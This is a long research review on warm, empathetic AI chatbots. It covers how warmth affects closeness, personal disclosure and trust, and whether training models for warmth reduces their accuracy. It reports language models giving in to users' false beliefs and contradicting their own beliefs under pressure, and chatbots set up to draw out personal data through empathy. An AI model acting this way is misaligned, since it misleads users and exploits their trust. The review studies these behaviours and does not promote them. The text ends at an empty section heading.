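In the first study, all the students believed their partner was human. After the deeper questions, those with an AI partner reported more closeness (4.48 on the nine-point scale) than those with a human one (3.85). After small talk, those with a human partner reported more (4.33 against 3.82), although that difference could be due to chance. The researchers had predicted that people would feel closer to humans, especially in the deeper conversations.

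The researchers think the AI did better because it was more forthcoming. Software that counts words about the self, emotions and social life scored the AI's deeper answers at 38 and the humans' at 32. Students felt closer to partners with higher scores and used slightly more personal language with them. People often hold back with strangers for fear of looking foolish, which doesn't constrain a model inventing a character.

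The evidence for this explanation is fairly weak. Only six AI characters and six humans supplied the deeper answers, and the researchers did not vary self-disclosure separately from the answers' other features. The correlation between a partner's disclosure and how close the student felt was .24, so disclosure explained about 6 per cent of the variance. The AI's answers may also have been more polished or likeable.

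A second study used only the deeper questions and told some students that their partner was an AI. These students reported less closeness than those who thought their partner was human (3.72 against 4.17) and wrote shorter answers (182 words on average against 198). Closeness still rose during the exchange, by 1.03 points under the AI label and 1.21 under the human one. More than half of the final gap was therefore there before the main questions began. The label seems to have lowered expectations more than it limited the growth of closeness. It made no detectable difference to the proportion of personal language in students' answers.

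Kleinert and colleagues' results don't fully support their title's claim that AI outperforms humans "only when labelled as human". The test of whether the label changed the AI's advantage over humans was inconclusive (p = .155), so the advantage may have shrunk under the AI label or stayed much the same.

The experiment also tested more than warmth, because the AI partner claimed to have a home town, friends and cherished memories, all fictional. This is relationship-seeking behaviour, which an assistant doesn't need in order to be kind. The partner's answers were written in advance and never responded to what the student said, so people can apparently feel closer to someone who only confides in them.

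Telari, Gabbiadini and Riva (2026), in *Can humans feel connected to AI?*, tested what happens when the chatbot does react. In their first experiment, 163 people in Italy chatted for eight minutes, about anything they liked, with one of three versions of a language model. Written instructions made one version relational (warm, empathetic and human-like) and another factual and task-oriented, while the third kept the model's default behaviour. People who got the relational version saw it as more human-like and more empathic, and felt closer to it, than people who got either of the others.

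The default chatbot scored about the same as the factual one, according to *Psychologists pinpoint the conversational mechanisms that help humans bond with AI*, a news report on the research (Dolan, 2026). So with that model, a developer had to ask for warmth to get these effects. This may not be true of newer assistants. Telari told Dolan that many public chatbots have become more relational over time.

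In the second experiment, with 158 people, the researchers varied the topic as well as the style. The chatbot asked either small-talk questions or deeper ones from the Fast Friends Procedure. The relational style again increased closeness. Deeper questions increased closeness only indirectly. They led people to disclose more, people who disclosed more found the chatbot more responsive, and people who found it responsive felt closer to it. The intimacy process model predicts this sequence.

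The researchers randomly assigned the conversational styles and questions, so the effects of both are well established for a short chat. How those effects came about is less certain. The researchers did not randomly assign people to feel understood, and people who already liked the chatbot might have described it as responsive for that reason. Kleinert's result also suggests that people can feel close without being understood, since the partners in that experiment could not understand anyone. But feeling understood is a reasonable explanation of why the relational style worked better than the factual one, and a chatbot can make people feel understood without inventing a childhood.

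### How much people disclose

Disclosure can be good for people, but it can also leave sensitive facts in a company's records. Ovsyannikova and colleagues cite an experiment in which talking about emotions for 25 minutes brought psychological benefits whether participants believed they were talking to an AI or to a person. For both reasons, researchers need to know how much people actually disclose, not only how comfortable they say they would be disclosing.

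*Dynamic In-Group Persona Generation for Enhancing Human-AI Rapport* (2026) traces the idea of reciprocal disclosure between people and machines to an experiment by Moon in 2000, in which people told a computer more about themselves after it had disclosed something to them. Lee and colleagues reported in 2020 that people also disclosed more to a chatbot that talked about its own feelings. The benefits seem to depend on whether the machine's disclosure is relevant and appropriate.

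Later results have been mixed. *Uncanny Valley in Conversation?* cites work in which a chatbot's deep self-disclosure did not create intimacy. *From Small Talk to Rapport* (2026) reports an experiment with a robot that talked about its supposed past conversations with other people. The results were the opposite of what the researchers had expected. Participants disclosed more when the robot directly prompted them to respond, but this did not carry over to the rest of the interaction. Some seem not to have regarded the robot's stories as real self-disclosure.

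People who feel listened to don't necessarily disclose more. *A Robot That Listens* (2025) compared an ordinary robot with two versions that gave more signs of listening. People rated the attentive robots as better listeners, but the three groups did not differ significantly in how much information, thought or feeling they disclosed. Tests for a steady increase across the versions just reached significance for information and feelings. The experiment may have been too small to detect a modest effect.

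A much larger effect appears in an experiment on legal advice. Wang (2026), in *Empathetic responses by AI legal assistants and user over-disclosure*, had 360 adults read about a consumer trying to get a refund, then read one of three replies from an AI legal assistant. All three gave the same legal advice, but one was purely factual, one added some sympathy and one added a great deal. Participants wrote what else they would tell the assistant, and two coders separated the facts the case needed from the information it did not.

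| What participants offered | Factual reply | Mildly empathetic reply | Highly empathetic reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Necessary case facts (average number) | 3.53 | 3.69 | 3.64 |
| Unnecessary personal details (average number) | 0.52 | 1.35 | 2.82 |
| Emotional venting (average number) | 0.22 | 0.65 | 1.18 |
| Answers mentioning family relationships | 4% | 14% | 30% |
| Answers mentioning finances | 5% | 18% | 28% |
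| Answers mentioning other people | 2% | 7% | 23% |

People shared more personal information when the replies were more sympathetic, but no more useful evidence. An overall disclosure score, weighted toward sensitive material, rose from 0.99 with the factual reply to 6.13 with the most empathetic one.

However, the warmest reply also included a request for the extra information ("slowly tell me more background"), and people may simply have complied. The milder reply contained much less encouragement of this kind and still tripled the overall score, so the request may not explain the whole effect. But the two researchers who rated the replies found more encouragement to disclose in the mild reply than in the factual one, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of sympathy.

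Participants also put no secrets of their own at risk, because they were answering on behalf of a fictional customer and Wang told them to leave out real names and account details. It is also easier to tell which details are unnecessary in a refund claim than in a conversation about health. For example, the man with the antidepressants might mention a herbal remedy to a kind assistant, and that detail matters to his care.

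Even in this controlled setting, people's stated comfort with telling the assistant more only partly predicted how much unnecessary information they offered. The correlation was .54, so the two measures shared about 29 per cent of their variance. Trust was a weaker predictor, with a correlation of .39.

In *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information*, Zhan, Carrillo and colleagues (2025) counted what people disclosed about themselves in live conversations. They randomly assigned 502 people to chat with an ordinary chatbot or with one of several they had set up to collect personal data. Some of these asked for it openly, while others offered empathy and reassurance along with their requests. Afterwards, the researchers told participants the study's full purpose and let them withdraw their data.

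The empathic chatbots collected much more personal information than the ordinary ones, but the ordinary ones rarely asked for any, so this difference doesn't isolate the effect of warmth. The blunt chatbots are a better comparison because they asked about as often as the empathic ones, and they collected more. Zhan and colleagues still call the empathic approach the most effective because people saw it as less of a privacy risk. People trusted the empathic chatbots about as much as the ordinary ones.

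The raw count also exaggerates the success of blunt requests, because people often answered them with lies. The researchers compared participants' answers with their recruitment records and confirmed false details from 40 people who admitted to making things up. Only 4 of the 40 had talked to an empathic chatbot, while 33 had talked to the less empathic data-collecting ones. Warmth seems to have made people less guarded and more honest. That would help when a patient describes symptoms to a well-run health service, but it is dangerous when a fraudster runs the chatbot.

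People may also say more if they think a human is reading. PsyPost's *Study finds users disclose more to AI chatbots introduced as human* covers an experiment in which 22 adults each talked to the same chatbot twice, once introduced as "Chatbot D12" and once as a research assistant named Sam. The result agrees with the shorter answers that Kleinert's students wrote under the AI label, although the sample was very small.

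An honest label does not fully protect users, however. Cao and colleagues, at Duke University, interviewed 21 American users who had experienced empathy from a chatbot. The recruitment materials did not mention privacy, so that participants would be less likely to say what they thought the researchers wanted to hear. In defining empathy, participants described five parts: understanding, resonating with a feeling, caring, expressing and helping. Most said that resonating and caring were essential to human empathy and that AI had neither. Yet they told chatbots more sensitive things than they otherwise would have, because the replies were useful and showed a detailed understanding of their situation.

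These interviews can't show how common this is, because everyone interviewed had already perceived empathy from a chatbot. People may also misjudge why they disclosed something. But the interviews fit the experiments well. In Rubin's studies, the AI label hurt replies most when they emphasised shared feeling and care. If people discount a chatbot's claims to care but accept that it understands them, a reminder that it has no feelings will do little to stop them disclosing.

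### Who responds most

In *I am here for you*, Kim, Xie and Yang (2025) showed 284 American children aged 11 to 15, and a parent of each, two short conversations in which a student complains to a chatbot that classmates ignored their ideas for a group project. Children this age are still learning to judge other people's minds and are sensitive to rejection. In the "relational" version, the chatbot says "I care, and I'm always here to listen to you, anytime." In the "transparent" version, it says that AI has no feelings and explains in general terms that being ignored can be upsetting. Both versions encourage the student to talk to the group.

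The adolescents more often preferred the relational chatbot, while parents were more inclined than their children to prefer the transparent one. On a five-point scale, the adolescents gave the relational chatbot higher average ratings for emotional closeness (3.62 against 2.83), human-likeness (4.03 against 3.30) and trust (3.95 against 3.64). They also rated it higher for helpfulness (4.29 against 3.88). That gap is wider than the one for trust, so the adolescents may have found the relational chatbot more useful, although Kim and colleagues describe their view of the two styles as similarly helpful.

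Adolescents who preferred the relational style reported worse relationships with family and peers, and more stress and anxiety, than those who preferred the transparent style or liked both. This gives a reason to expect that a relational chatbot will attract adolescents who are already struggling. But because the participants only read someone else's conversation and said which style they preferred, the study doesn't show that the chatbot makes them worse off or that they would come to depend on it.

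The relational chatbot combined sympathy with a claim to care and a promise to always be available, while the transparent one was honest about being a machine but rather stiff. The study also left out an important option, a chatbot that is warm and honest and makes no such promises, so it doesn't show how the same children would have reacted to one.

Some adults dislike warmth from a machine. In *Factors Shaping Trust and Satisfaction With AI Medical Chatbots* (2026), caregivers read imagined exchanges about children's infections. Warmth affected their satisfaction overall, but 18 of them rejected empathetic language from AI altogether. They found it performative or manipulative, and it made the chatbot less credible to them. Kleinert and colleagues found a hint of a similar division in an exploratory analysis that needs repeating. Students who cared strongly about the welfare of people and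 nature felt closer to partners labelled as human, but not to partners labelled as AI. If the pattern is real, one fixed level of warmth will put off some users and strongly attract others.

### Predictions about imagined chatbots

The weakest evidence on warmth comes from people who imagine a conversation and predict how it would affect them. *Emotionally intelligent AI chatbots improve mental health but destroy real-world social ties* (Petrova, 2026) describes research of this kind by Gupta, Saxena and Kataria, who asked 167 college students to imagine feeling lonely and turning to a digital friend. Half read about a chatbot that responded with deep empathy, and half about one that gave more generic replies. Those who read about the empathic chatbot expected to feel better but less connected to other people. How close they expected to feel to the chatbot seemed to explain both predictions.

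In a second experiment, with 350 students, some imagined seeing the chatbot beside them through augmented reality, which overlays digital images on a view of the real room. Those students predicted even more comfort and even weaker social ties.

The headline of Petrova's article presents these predictions as things that happened, but none of the students used the chatbot in the experiments or lost touch with a friend because of it. They may have been relying on a common belief that comforting machines make people withdraw, which the story strongly encouraged. The researchers did have some evidence from real users. They had first read public comments about chatbots, including posts in a Reddit community for the companion app Replika, where some users said they were neglecting their friends. But people with a strong story to tell are more likely to post, and lonely people may be more likely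 to download the app. To find out whether warmth weakens social ties, researchers would have to assign people to warm or cold chatbots for weeks and measure how much time they spend with others.

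## Model experiments on whether training for warmth costs accuracy

A warm reply can make someone feel understood and still be wrong. To test whether warmth makes wrong answers more common, researchers can make a warmer copy of a language model, ask both versions the same questions and count the mistakes. The versions start out identical, so any difference comes from what the researchers did to the copy, although they may have changed more than its warmth. No people take part, so these tests cannot show whether people would believe the mistakes.

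Ibrahim and colleagues at the Oxford Internet Institute published the best-known experiment of this kind in *Nature* in April 2026. The models they trained to be warmer made more mistakes than the originals, especially when the user sounded sad or had already suggested a wrong answer. In October 2026, Shi, Mehreen and colleagues argued in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* that most of the damage in experiments like this comes from the training data, not from warmth.

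### How the Oxford study worked

The Oxford researchers started with ShareGPT, a public collection of about 100,000 conversations that ChatGPT users had donated. They sorted these into six types, such as factual questions, requests for advice and requests that ChatGPT had refused. They then took equal numbers of each type, for a total of 1,617 conversations containing 3,667 replies. Without this balance, a model might have become warm only when writing poems, or have stopped refusing harmful requests because its training data contained no refusals.

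The researchers then told GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to rewrite every reply as if the user's closest friend were speaking, with empathy, reassurance and a relaxed style. They compared 50 of the rewrites with the originals to check that the facts had stayed the same.

The researchers fine-tuned five models: Llama-8B, Llama-70B, Mistral-Small, Qwen-32B and GPT-4o. The number before "B" is the model's size in billions of parameters, the internal values that training adjusts. Warmth rose steeply during the first two passes through the data and then levelled off, so they compared each original model with its fine-tuned version after two passes.

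Their crude automatic measure of warmth calculates whether a text is more likely to follow words like "My friend said" or "The stranger said". When Shi and colleagues checked it against human ratings, it identified the more empathic of two replies only 31 per cent of the time, which is worse than guessing, largely because it gave higher scores to very short, neutral replies. But people also rated the fine-tuned models' replies as warmer than the originals', so the training does seem to have made the models warmer.

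Both versions of each model then answered questions from four tests. TriviaQA covers general knowledge, TruthfulQA covers common misconceptions, and a set from the MASK benchmark covers conspiracy theories. The fourth, MedQA, consists of medical exam questions, which the researchers reworded to sound like someone asking about a relative. They used 500 questions from each test except the conspiracy set, which has only 125. The models answered in their own words, and GPT-4o marked the answers against a key. On a sample of 235 answers, it agreed with one human marker 90 per cent of the time and with another 86 per cent of the time.

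The researchers also had the user begin some versions of a question by expressing sadness, anger or happiness, describing their relationship with the model, or saying how much was at stake. Some versions also included a wrong answer that the user believed, such as that the capital of France is London. Across all versions, the researchers analysed about 440,000 answers.

### How much accuracy fell

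| Questions | Extra errors by warm models (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Medical questions | 8.6 |
| Common misconceptions | 8.4 |
| Conspiracy theories | 5.4 |
| General knowledge | 4.9 |
| **All four tests, plain questions** | **7.43** |
| All four tests, user expresses admiration for the model | 5.24 |
| All four tests, user is sad | 11.9 |
| All four tests, user states a false belief | 11 |

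The overall figure of 7.43 means about seven more wrong answers per hundred plain questions. It comes from a regression, a statistical model that estimates the effect of warmth while holding the test and the language model constant. The original models were wrong between 4 and 35 per cent of the time, depending on the test, so this is a substantial increase. The relative increase in errors averaged 60 per cent.

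Some of the warm models' mistakes were strange. In an example from the preprint of *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2025), the warm GPT-4o was asked about the deadliest war in which the United States did not take part. It said how special it was that the user felt comfortable sharing, named the Second World War, and added that the United States had played a significant role in it. In another example, from the project page, a warm model asked about the myth that coughing can stop a heart attack said it was "fascinating how it can sometimes provide relief".

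Training for warmth increased sycophancy, but by less than the 11-point figure for false beliefs suggests. Most of the 11 points reflects a general loss of accuracy, since warm models made more mistakes even when the user expressed no view. In the preprint's regression, stating a false belief widened the gap between warm and original models by 3.4 points.

The abstract in *Nature* reports that error rates rose by 10 to 30 percentage points, a much larger increase than any of these averages. The preprint's results for each model show where such large figures come from.

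| Model | Plain question | Sad user | Sad user with a false belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-8B | 0.3 | 13.0 | 15.1 |
| Llama-70B | 4.8 | 11.5 | 10.2 |
| Mistral-Small | 15.1 | 9.2 | 13.9 |
| Qwen-32B | 9.7 | 20.8 | 27.5 |
| GPT-4o | 4.1 | 2.3 | 6.9 |

These figures are again extra errors in percentage points. The increase reached 10 points in only about a third of the 90 combinations of model and message type, and nearly all of those involved Mistral-Small or Qwen-32B. The range in the abstract therefore seems to describe the worse cases, while 7.43 points is the average increase for a plain question.

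Rocher, Ibrahim and Hafner (2026) write in the university's press release, *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes*, that warm chatbots made "between 10 and 30 per cent more mistakes". This wording adds to the confusion. If a model gets 20 answers in 100 wrong, 30 per cent more mistakes would bring the total to 26, but an increase of 30 percentage points would bring it to 50.

The table also shows that users' sadness greatly increased the accuracy lost to warmth training in the two Llama models and Qwen-32B, but the loss was smaller than usual in Mistral-Small and GPT-4o. The 11.9-point average is a warning about what can happen when a warm model talks to an unhappy user, but it doesn't apply to every model.

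### Checks on other explanations

Fine-tuning can damage a model in ways unrelated to tone, so the Oxford researchers ran several checks. They first tested general ability with a broad multiple-choice exam (MMLU) and school maths problems (GSM8K). Scores barely changed, except that Llama-8B fell from 64 to 55 per cent on MMLU. Most of the warm models had apparently retained their knowledge but used it less reliably in open-ended answers.

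The warm models refused harmful requests about as often as the originals, so weaker safeguards do not explain the errors either. However, the models differed in how often they declined test questions. The original Llama-70B declined 633 medical questions across all versions of the questions, while the warm one declined only 50. The researchers left these refusals out of the medical scores, so the warm model may have looked worse because it attempted harder questions. But Mistral-Small and Qwen-32B, which lost the most accuracy on plain questions, declined slightly more medical questions after training.

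The warm replies were also shorter, averaging 734 characters against 877. This could have lowered their scores, because GPT-4o marked an answer as correct if any part of it matched the key, so longer answers had more chances to match. Adjusting for length reduced the average loss in accuracy only slightly, from 7.43 to 6.99 points.

The most informative check was training for coldness. GPT-4o rewrote the warm replies to remove the friendliness but keep the information, and the researchers fine-tuned Qwen-32B, Llama-70B and GPT-4o on the results. Qwen-32B and GPT-4o stayed close to their original accuracy. Llama-70B became 4 to 8 points more accurate, depending on the type of message, whereas the version trained on warm replies had become 3 to 11 points less accurate.

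The cold models' results also suggest that GPT-4o did not introduce many factual errors when it made the replies warm. If it had, many of those errors would have survived into the cold versions, and the cold models would probably have got worse too. The comparison is imperfect because the cold replies were direct and concise as well as unfriendly, and because the researchers had to train the cold GPT-4o more gently than the warm one to keep it stable.

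Finally, the researchers asked for warmth in a system prompt instead of training for it. The effects were smaller and less consistent. According to the preprint, Qwen-32B's accuracy fell 4 points on plain questions and 9 points when the user stated a false belief. Llama-70B's accuracy rose 4 points on plain questions and hardly changed when the user stated a false belief.

Ibrahim and colleagues suggest two reasons why warmth might reduce accuracy. People who are being kind often soften the truth or avoid contradicting each other, so a model trained on human writing may learn warmth and evasiveness together. People who rate replies during training may also reward warmth over correctness. The study did not test either explanation.

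### The case for blaming the training data

Shi and colleagues focus on the Oxford study's lack of a comparison model trained on the same conversations with the original, unrewritten replies. The study's warm models learned from long, casual conversations but were tested on single factual questions. A model can get worse at tasks that differ from its latest training, a problem called distribution shift. The comparison model is needed to measure how much damage the conversations do without any added warmth.

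Shi and colleagues did this with a larger sample of 15,870 ShareGPT conversations. They made three versions of the data. One kept ChatGPT's original replies, one made every reply warm, and one had an adaptive tone, which was warm for emotional topics but direct, firm or professional elsewhere. They fine-tuned three models on each version: Llama-8B, Qwen3-8B and an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. Averaging their results over the three models gives these changes in score, in percentage points:

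| Test | Original replies | Warm replies | Adaptive replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| School maths | −13 | −8 | −6 |
| Common misconceptions | −7 | −6 | −5 |
| General knowledge | −7 | −7 | −8 |
| Medical questions | −5 | −5 | −4 |

Training on the original replies lowered accuracy about as much as training on the warm ones, and more in maths. The largest loss was on the maths problems, where DeepSeek's score fell from 82 to 55 per cent with the original replies and to 59 per cent with the warm ones. On the three factual tests that both studies used, the average loss was 6.3 points with the original replies, 5.9 with the warm ones and 5.8 with the adaptive ones. Shi and colleagues conclude that the root cause is the distribution shift rather than warmth.

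This is a strong result for the models they trained. A drop in accuracy after warmth training doesn't by itself show that warmth caused the drop, because similar training without warmth may have the same effect.

### Why the two studies disagree

The mismatch between training data and tests probably didn't cause all the damage in the Oxford study. The cold-trained models learned from the same conversations as the warm models, and their training data was just as unlike the tests, but they did not get worse.

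Results from system prompts also count against this explanation, because prompting involves no training data that could be mismatched. Shi and colleagues gave Llama-8B the Oxford study's warm instructions and compared the results with those from a prompt that asked for accurate answers without emotional language. With the warm prompt, the model's score fell from 74 to 58 per cent on common misconceptions, from 55 to 43 per cent on the medical exam questions, and from 43 to 22 per cent on a test of medical reasoning. The comparison prompt's emphasis on accuracy may explain part of these gaps, but something about the warm instructions still did serious harm on all three tests. The warm prompt also raised the model's maths score from 39 to 65 per cent, perhaps because the longer instructions helped it organise its reasoning.

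Model size is one likely reason for the disagreement. Shi and colleagues fine-tuned only small models, and Llama-8B was the only model that both studies fine-tuned. In the Oxford study, this was the model that lost almost 9 points on the multiple-choice exam, which suggests that fine-tuning had damaged it more generally. The Oxford researchers did not train a cold version of it. Shi's explanation may therefore be right for Llama-8B and wrong for Llama-70B and Qwen-32B.

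Shi and colleagues also trained on almost ten times as many conversations, though with one pass instead of two. Their learning rate, which controls how much each batch of examples changes the model, was twice as high. Both the extra conversations and the higher learning rate would make unsuitable data more harmful.

The two studies also used different kinds of replies. In the Oxford study, GPT-4o had rewritten both the warm and the cold replies, while Shi's control used ChatGPT's old replies unchanged. If GPT-4o's rewriting improved the replies, the cold training might have hidden some damage that the original replies would have caused. To settle this, researchers would have to train the same large models on original, neutral, cold and warm versions of the same replies.

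Some of the losses in Shi's scores after training may reflect trouble with the answer format more than lost ability. The original Llama-8B got 77 per cent of the school maths problems right in the Oxford study, where it could reason step by step, but only 39 per cent in Shi's, which required the answer in a strict format.

### Matching the tone to the task

If mismatched data is the problem, training on material closer to the tests should reduce the damage. Shi and colleagues put together 4,803 examples covering maths, logic, law, medicine, safety, mistaken users and mental health. GPT-4o wrote two answers to each. In one set, every answer was warm. In the other, the tone depended on the subject:

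| Tone | Used for | Share of examples |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | Maths, logic, law | 39.6% |
| Professional | Medicine, safety | 29.1% |
| Warm | Emotional support | 16.7% |
| Firm | Users' mistaken or questionable claims | 14.6% |

On the same three factual tests, uniform warmth now lowered scores by an average of only 0.6 points, compared with 5.9 after training on ShareGPT. The adaptive version lowered them by 1.9 points, so it was no better at preserving factual knowledge.

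This supports the idea that the choice of training data matters a great deal. It does not prove that the mismatch caused the earlier losses, because the new dataset also differed in other ways. It was smaller, GPT-4o wrote its answers from scratch, and some of its examples came from the practice sections of the tests. The experiment also had no version with a neutral tone.

Uniform warmth did lower scores on another MASK test, which measures honesty under pressure. The test first establishes what a model believes and then gives it a reason to say something else, such as a user demanding an article proving that the moon landing was a hoax. A model fails if it contradicts its own belief.

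| Model | Honest before training | After uniformly warm training | After adaptive training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-8B | 50% | 27% | 42% |
| Qwen3-8B | 31% | 22% | 51% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (8B) | 68% | 55% | 62% |

All three models became less honest with uniform warmth and did better with the adaptive tone. The test has only 125 items, so differences of less than roughly 12 points could be due to chance. The fall from 50 to 27 per cent in Llama-8B is well beyond that, but the fall in Qwen3-8B is not.

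Both versions used the same questions, so different subject matter cannot explain why the adaptive models were more honest. But warmth alone may not have made the difference. The firm answers also gave the adaptive models practice at disagreeing with users, which changed the content as well as the tone. An answer that was both warm and firm might have worked just as well, but Shi and colleagues did not test one.

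With the adaptive tone, Llama-8B also resisted agreeing with the user's stated opinions 9.6 per cent of the time, up from 3.7 per cent, while uniform warmth made no difference. That rate is still very low, although many of the questions, which were about politics, philosophy and AI research, had no agreed answer. The adaptive version's score on a programming test fell from 43 to 32 per cent. The adaptive models seemed less empathic than the uniformly warm ones. Shi and colleagues scored the untrained, adaptive and uniformly warm versions of each model on six automatic measures of empathy, and the uniformly warm version came first in 17 of 18 comparisons.

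Asking for an adaptive tone in a system prompt had similar limits. GPT-4o-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, answered 73 per cent of the general-knowledge questions correctly with the plain prompt, 62 per cent when told to be warm all the time, and 75 per cent when told to be warm only about emotional matters. The test required an exact match, so chatty phrasing may have lowered the score for the always-warm prompt. On counselling questions, the selective prompt made GPT-4o-mini less empathic than the plain prompt, which told it not to use emotional language. The model seems to have applied the selective prompt's instruction to avoid "unnecessary warmth" too broadly.

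Shi and colleagues also tested how emotional messages affect these models by adding a sad, angry, happy or desperate sentence to ordinary test questions. They did not find the large losses that the Oxford study reported for sad users. On the three factual tests, the uniformly warm Llama-8B lost about 2 points on average and the untrained one lost nothing, while both versions of DeepSeek lost a little under 2 points. Honesty under pressure improved in all the models tested. Medical reasoning scores fell more, with the untrained Llama-8B dropping from 43 to 29 per cent, partly because it sometimes suggested crisis support instead of answering the question.

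A last experiment used reinforcement learning, in which a model generates replies and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. Shi and colleagues had Qwen2.5-7B write eight replies to each emotional message, and another model scored them, mainly for empathy. After training, Qwen's empathy score on counselling questions rose from 3.59 to 3.92 out of 5. Its general knowledge score fell from 35 to 29 per cent, and its score for honesty under pressure fell from 26 to 20 per cent. Its maths score did not change, and its medical exam score rose slightly.

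This is weak evidence, since it comes from one small model and one training run. The fall in honesty is also small enough to be due to chance. The experiment had no comparison model trained with a different kind of reward, a gap that Shi and colleagues also criticised in the Oxford study. The scoring included a judgement of overall quality, but nobody checked the replies against correct answers, so the model could have earned a high score for a kind but wrong reply.

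Together, the two studies support a narrower claim than either title suggests. Making a model warm in every situation can reduce its accuracy or honesty, but the size of the reduction depends on the model, the training data and the method, and it is sometimes close to zero. The results from the cold-trained models make it unlikely that the decline came entirely from something other than warmth. Shi's results make it equally unlikely that the effect is always 7.43 points. Ibrahim and colleagues did not claim that every way of adding warmth would have the same effect, and they suggested training on examples of warm but honest disagreement, such as the replies of skilled therapists.

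### Newer models

Both studies used models that are old by late 2026. GPT-4o and the Llama models date from 2024, and the newest of the others from 2025. Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026), in *FIGS*, tested eight models from 2026, including OpenAI's GPT-6-Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. They changed only the system prompt, so their results can't settle whether training for warmth reduces accuracy. But they scored sycophancy separately from failures to respond properly to the user's feelings, so readers can see whether reducing one increases the other.

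In a test by Pulipaka and colleagues, a simulated user pressures the model over five messages. In one conversation, the user is anxious about a performance review and wants help to justify manipulating test data. Another model then gives one mark for sycophancy, such as giving in without new evidence or praising the user too much, and another for what the researchers call calibrated validation. A model can fail on calibrated validation by ignoring what the user shared, misrepresenting it or overriding the user's choices, which are mostly ways of being too cold.

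With an ordinary prompt, the models were often sycophantic and rarely cold. They failed on sycophancy in between 26 and 64 per cent of the conversations designed to test it, while seven of the eight failed on validation less than 6 per cent of the time. The exception, xAI's Grok 4.6, had the lowest rate of sycophancy (26.2 per cent) and the highest rate of validation failures (26.4 per cent). GPT-6-Astra was almost as resistant to pressure, with a sycophancy rate of 27.4 per cent, but failed on validation only 0.9 per cent of the time, so a model apparently doesn't have to be cold to resist pressure.

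Telling the models to put accuracy first greatly reduced sycophancy but made them colder. The change was largest in Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash:

| Prompt for Gemini 3.8 Flash | Sycophancy failures | Validation failures |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 64.4% | 5.5% |
| Accuracy first | 7.4% | 41.8% |
| Accurate and warm | 24.9% | Under 2% |

Pulipaka and colleagues used the third prompt to instruct four models to hold their position under pressure and also to recognise what the user had shared. It cut sycophancy by about half or more in all four without increasing validation failures. GPT-6-Astra's sycophancy rate fell from 27.4 to 8.2 per cent. The accuracy-first prompt reduced sycophancy further, so some of the trade-off remained.

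The researchers wrote the combined prompt with their own scoring rules in mind, so it may work less well elsewhere. They also chose difficult scenarios, so the failure rates do not measure how often these models give in during ordinary use. Of the sycophantic failures that the marking model cited, 94 per cent came after the first reply, once the user had started to push back, so single-question tests would have missed them.

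## Single-session experiments on trusting and following the chatbot

A wrong answer does little damage if the user ignores it. To find out whether people accept a warm assistant's mistakes, researchers have to give them a warm or neutral assistant, include both right and wrong answers, and record which ones people follow. They need both kinds of answer because warmth could make people follow the assistant more whether it is right or wrong, which would increase overreliance and reduce underreliance.

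### Accepting right and wrong answers

Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, ran the most direct test. They had 199 people answer six multiple-choice questions with help from a chatbot running on GPT-4.1, a 2025 OpenAI model. They chose questions that careless searchers tend to get wrong. One asked which single man-eating animal has caused the most deaths. The right answer was the Champawat tigress, and the chatbot's wrong answer was the Anopheles mosquito.

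Each person saw three right answers and three wrong ones. The researchers randomly chose which questions got wrong answers and whether the person had a warm or a neutral chatbot throughout. To keep the content the same, they had the warm chatbot rewrite the neutral one's answers. Every warm answer opened with "Amazing question!", used emojis and emotional words, and ended with an offer to explore the topic further. Participants could ask the chatbot more questions, press a web search button or visit any other site, while a browser extension recorded the pages they opened.

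Warmth did not detectably change whether people checked the chatbot's answers. Checking seemed to be mostly habit, since 82 people opened ordinary websites for all six questions and 63 never opened one. Warmth also had no detectable effect on how many questions people got right, but people with the warm chatbot were more likely to choose its answer when that answer was wrong.

| Chatbot's answer | Odds of agreeing with the warm chatbot, relative to the neutral one | 95% confidence interval | p-value |
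|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 2.05 | 1.08 to 3.92 | .030 |
| Right | 1.93 | 0.97 to 3.84 | .057 |
| All answers | 1.60 | 0.94 to 2.72 | .077 |

The odds are the chance of agreeing divided by the chance of not agreeing, so a ratio of 1 would mean that warmth had no effect. Doubling the odds would take someone from a 40 per cent chance of agreeing to 57 per cent. (The paper gives the three estimates as log-odds of 0.72, 0.66 and 0.47. The last comes from a separate statistical model, so it need not fall between the other two.)

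Yazan and colleagues emphasise the first row and conclude that warmth increases overreliance. That fairly describes the result for wrong answers, but it does not mean that warmth matters more when the chatbot is wrong. They did not test whether the effect differed between right and wrong answers, and the two estimates are almost the same, although one is just significant at the .05 level and the other just misses it. The simplest interpretation is that warmth made people somewhat more willing to follow the chatbot, whether it was right or wrong.

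Even that is uncertain. The result for wrong answers was the only significant effect of warmth in the study's eight main analyses. These analyses also adjusted for participants' trust in chatbots and for how hard they thought each question was for the chatbot. Participants gave both ratings after seeing the warm or neutral answers. If warmth changed these ratings, adjusting for them could have made its effect look larger or smaller than it was.

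People accepted more wrong answers from the chatbot without getting noticeably fewer questions right, partly because each question had four options. Someone who rejected the chatbot's wrong answer could still choose one of the two other wrong ones, so some of the people who accepted its mistake would probably have been wrong anyway. Any extra agreement with the chatbot's right answers would also have offset some of the losses.

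The researchers describe the influence of warmth as subconscious, partly because only seven participants mentioned warmth when asked how they had decided whether to trust the chatbot. Four of the seven counted its manner as a reason not to trust it. But people may notice a friendly tone and not think it worth mentioning, so the small number of mentions is weak evidence about whether participants were aware of the warmth.

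The warm version was also rather extreme. "Amazing question!" is praise as well as warmth, and hearing it six times could irritate people. Participants did not find the neutral version cold, rating its warmth at 4.78 on a seven-point scale, against 5.66 for the warm version. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about a quietly sympathetic assistant or a curt one.

People's general trust in chatbots had a clearer effect. People who trusted chatbots more did better when the chatbot was right and worse when it was wrong. Those who thought a question was too hard for the chatbot rejected more of its mistakes, but also more of its correct answers.

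### A cheerful financial adviser

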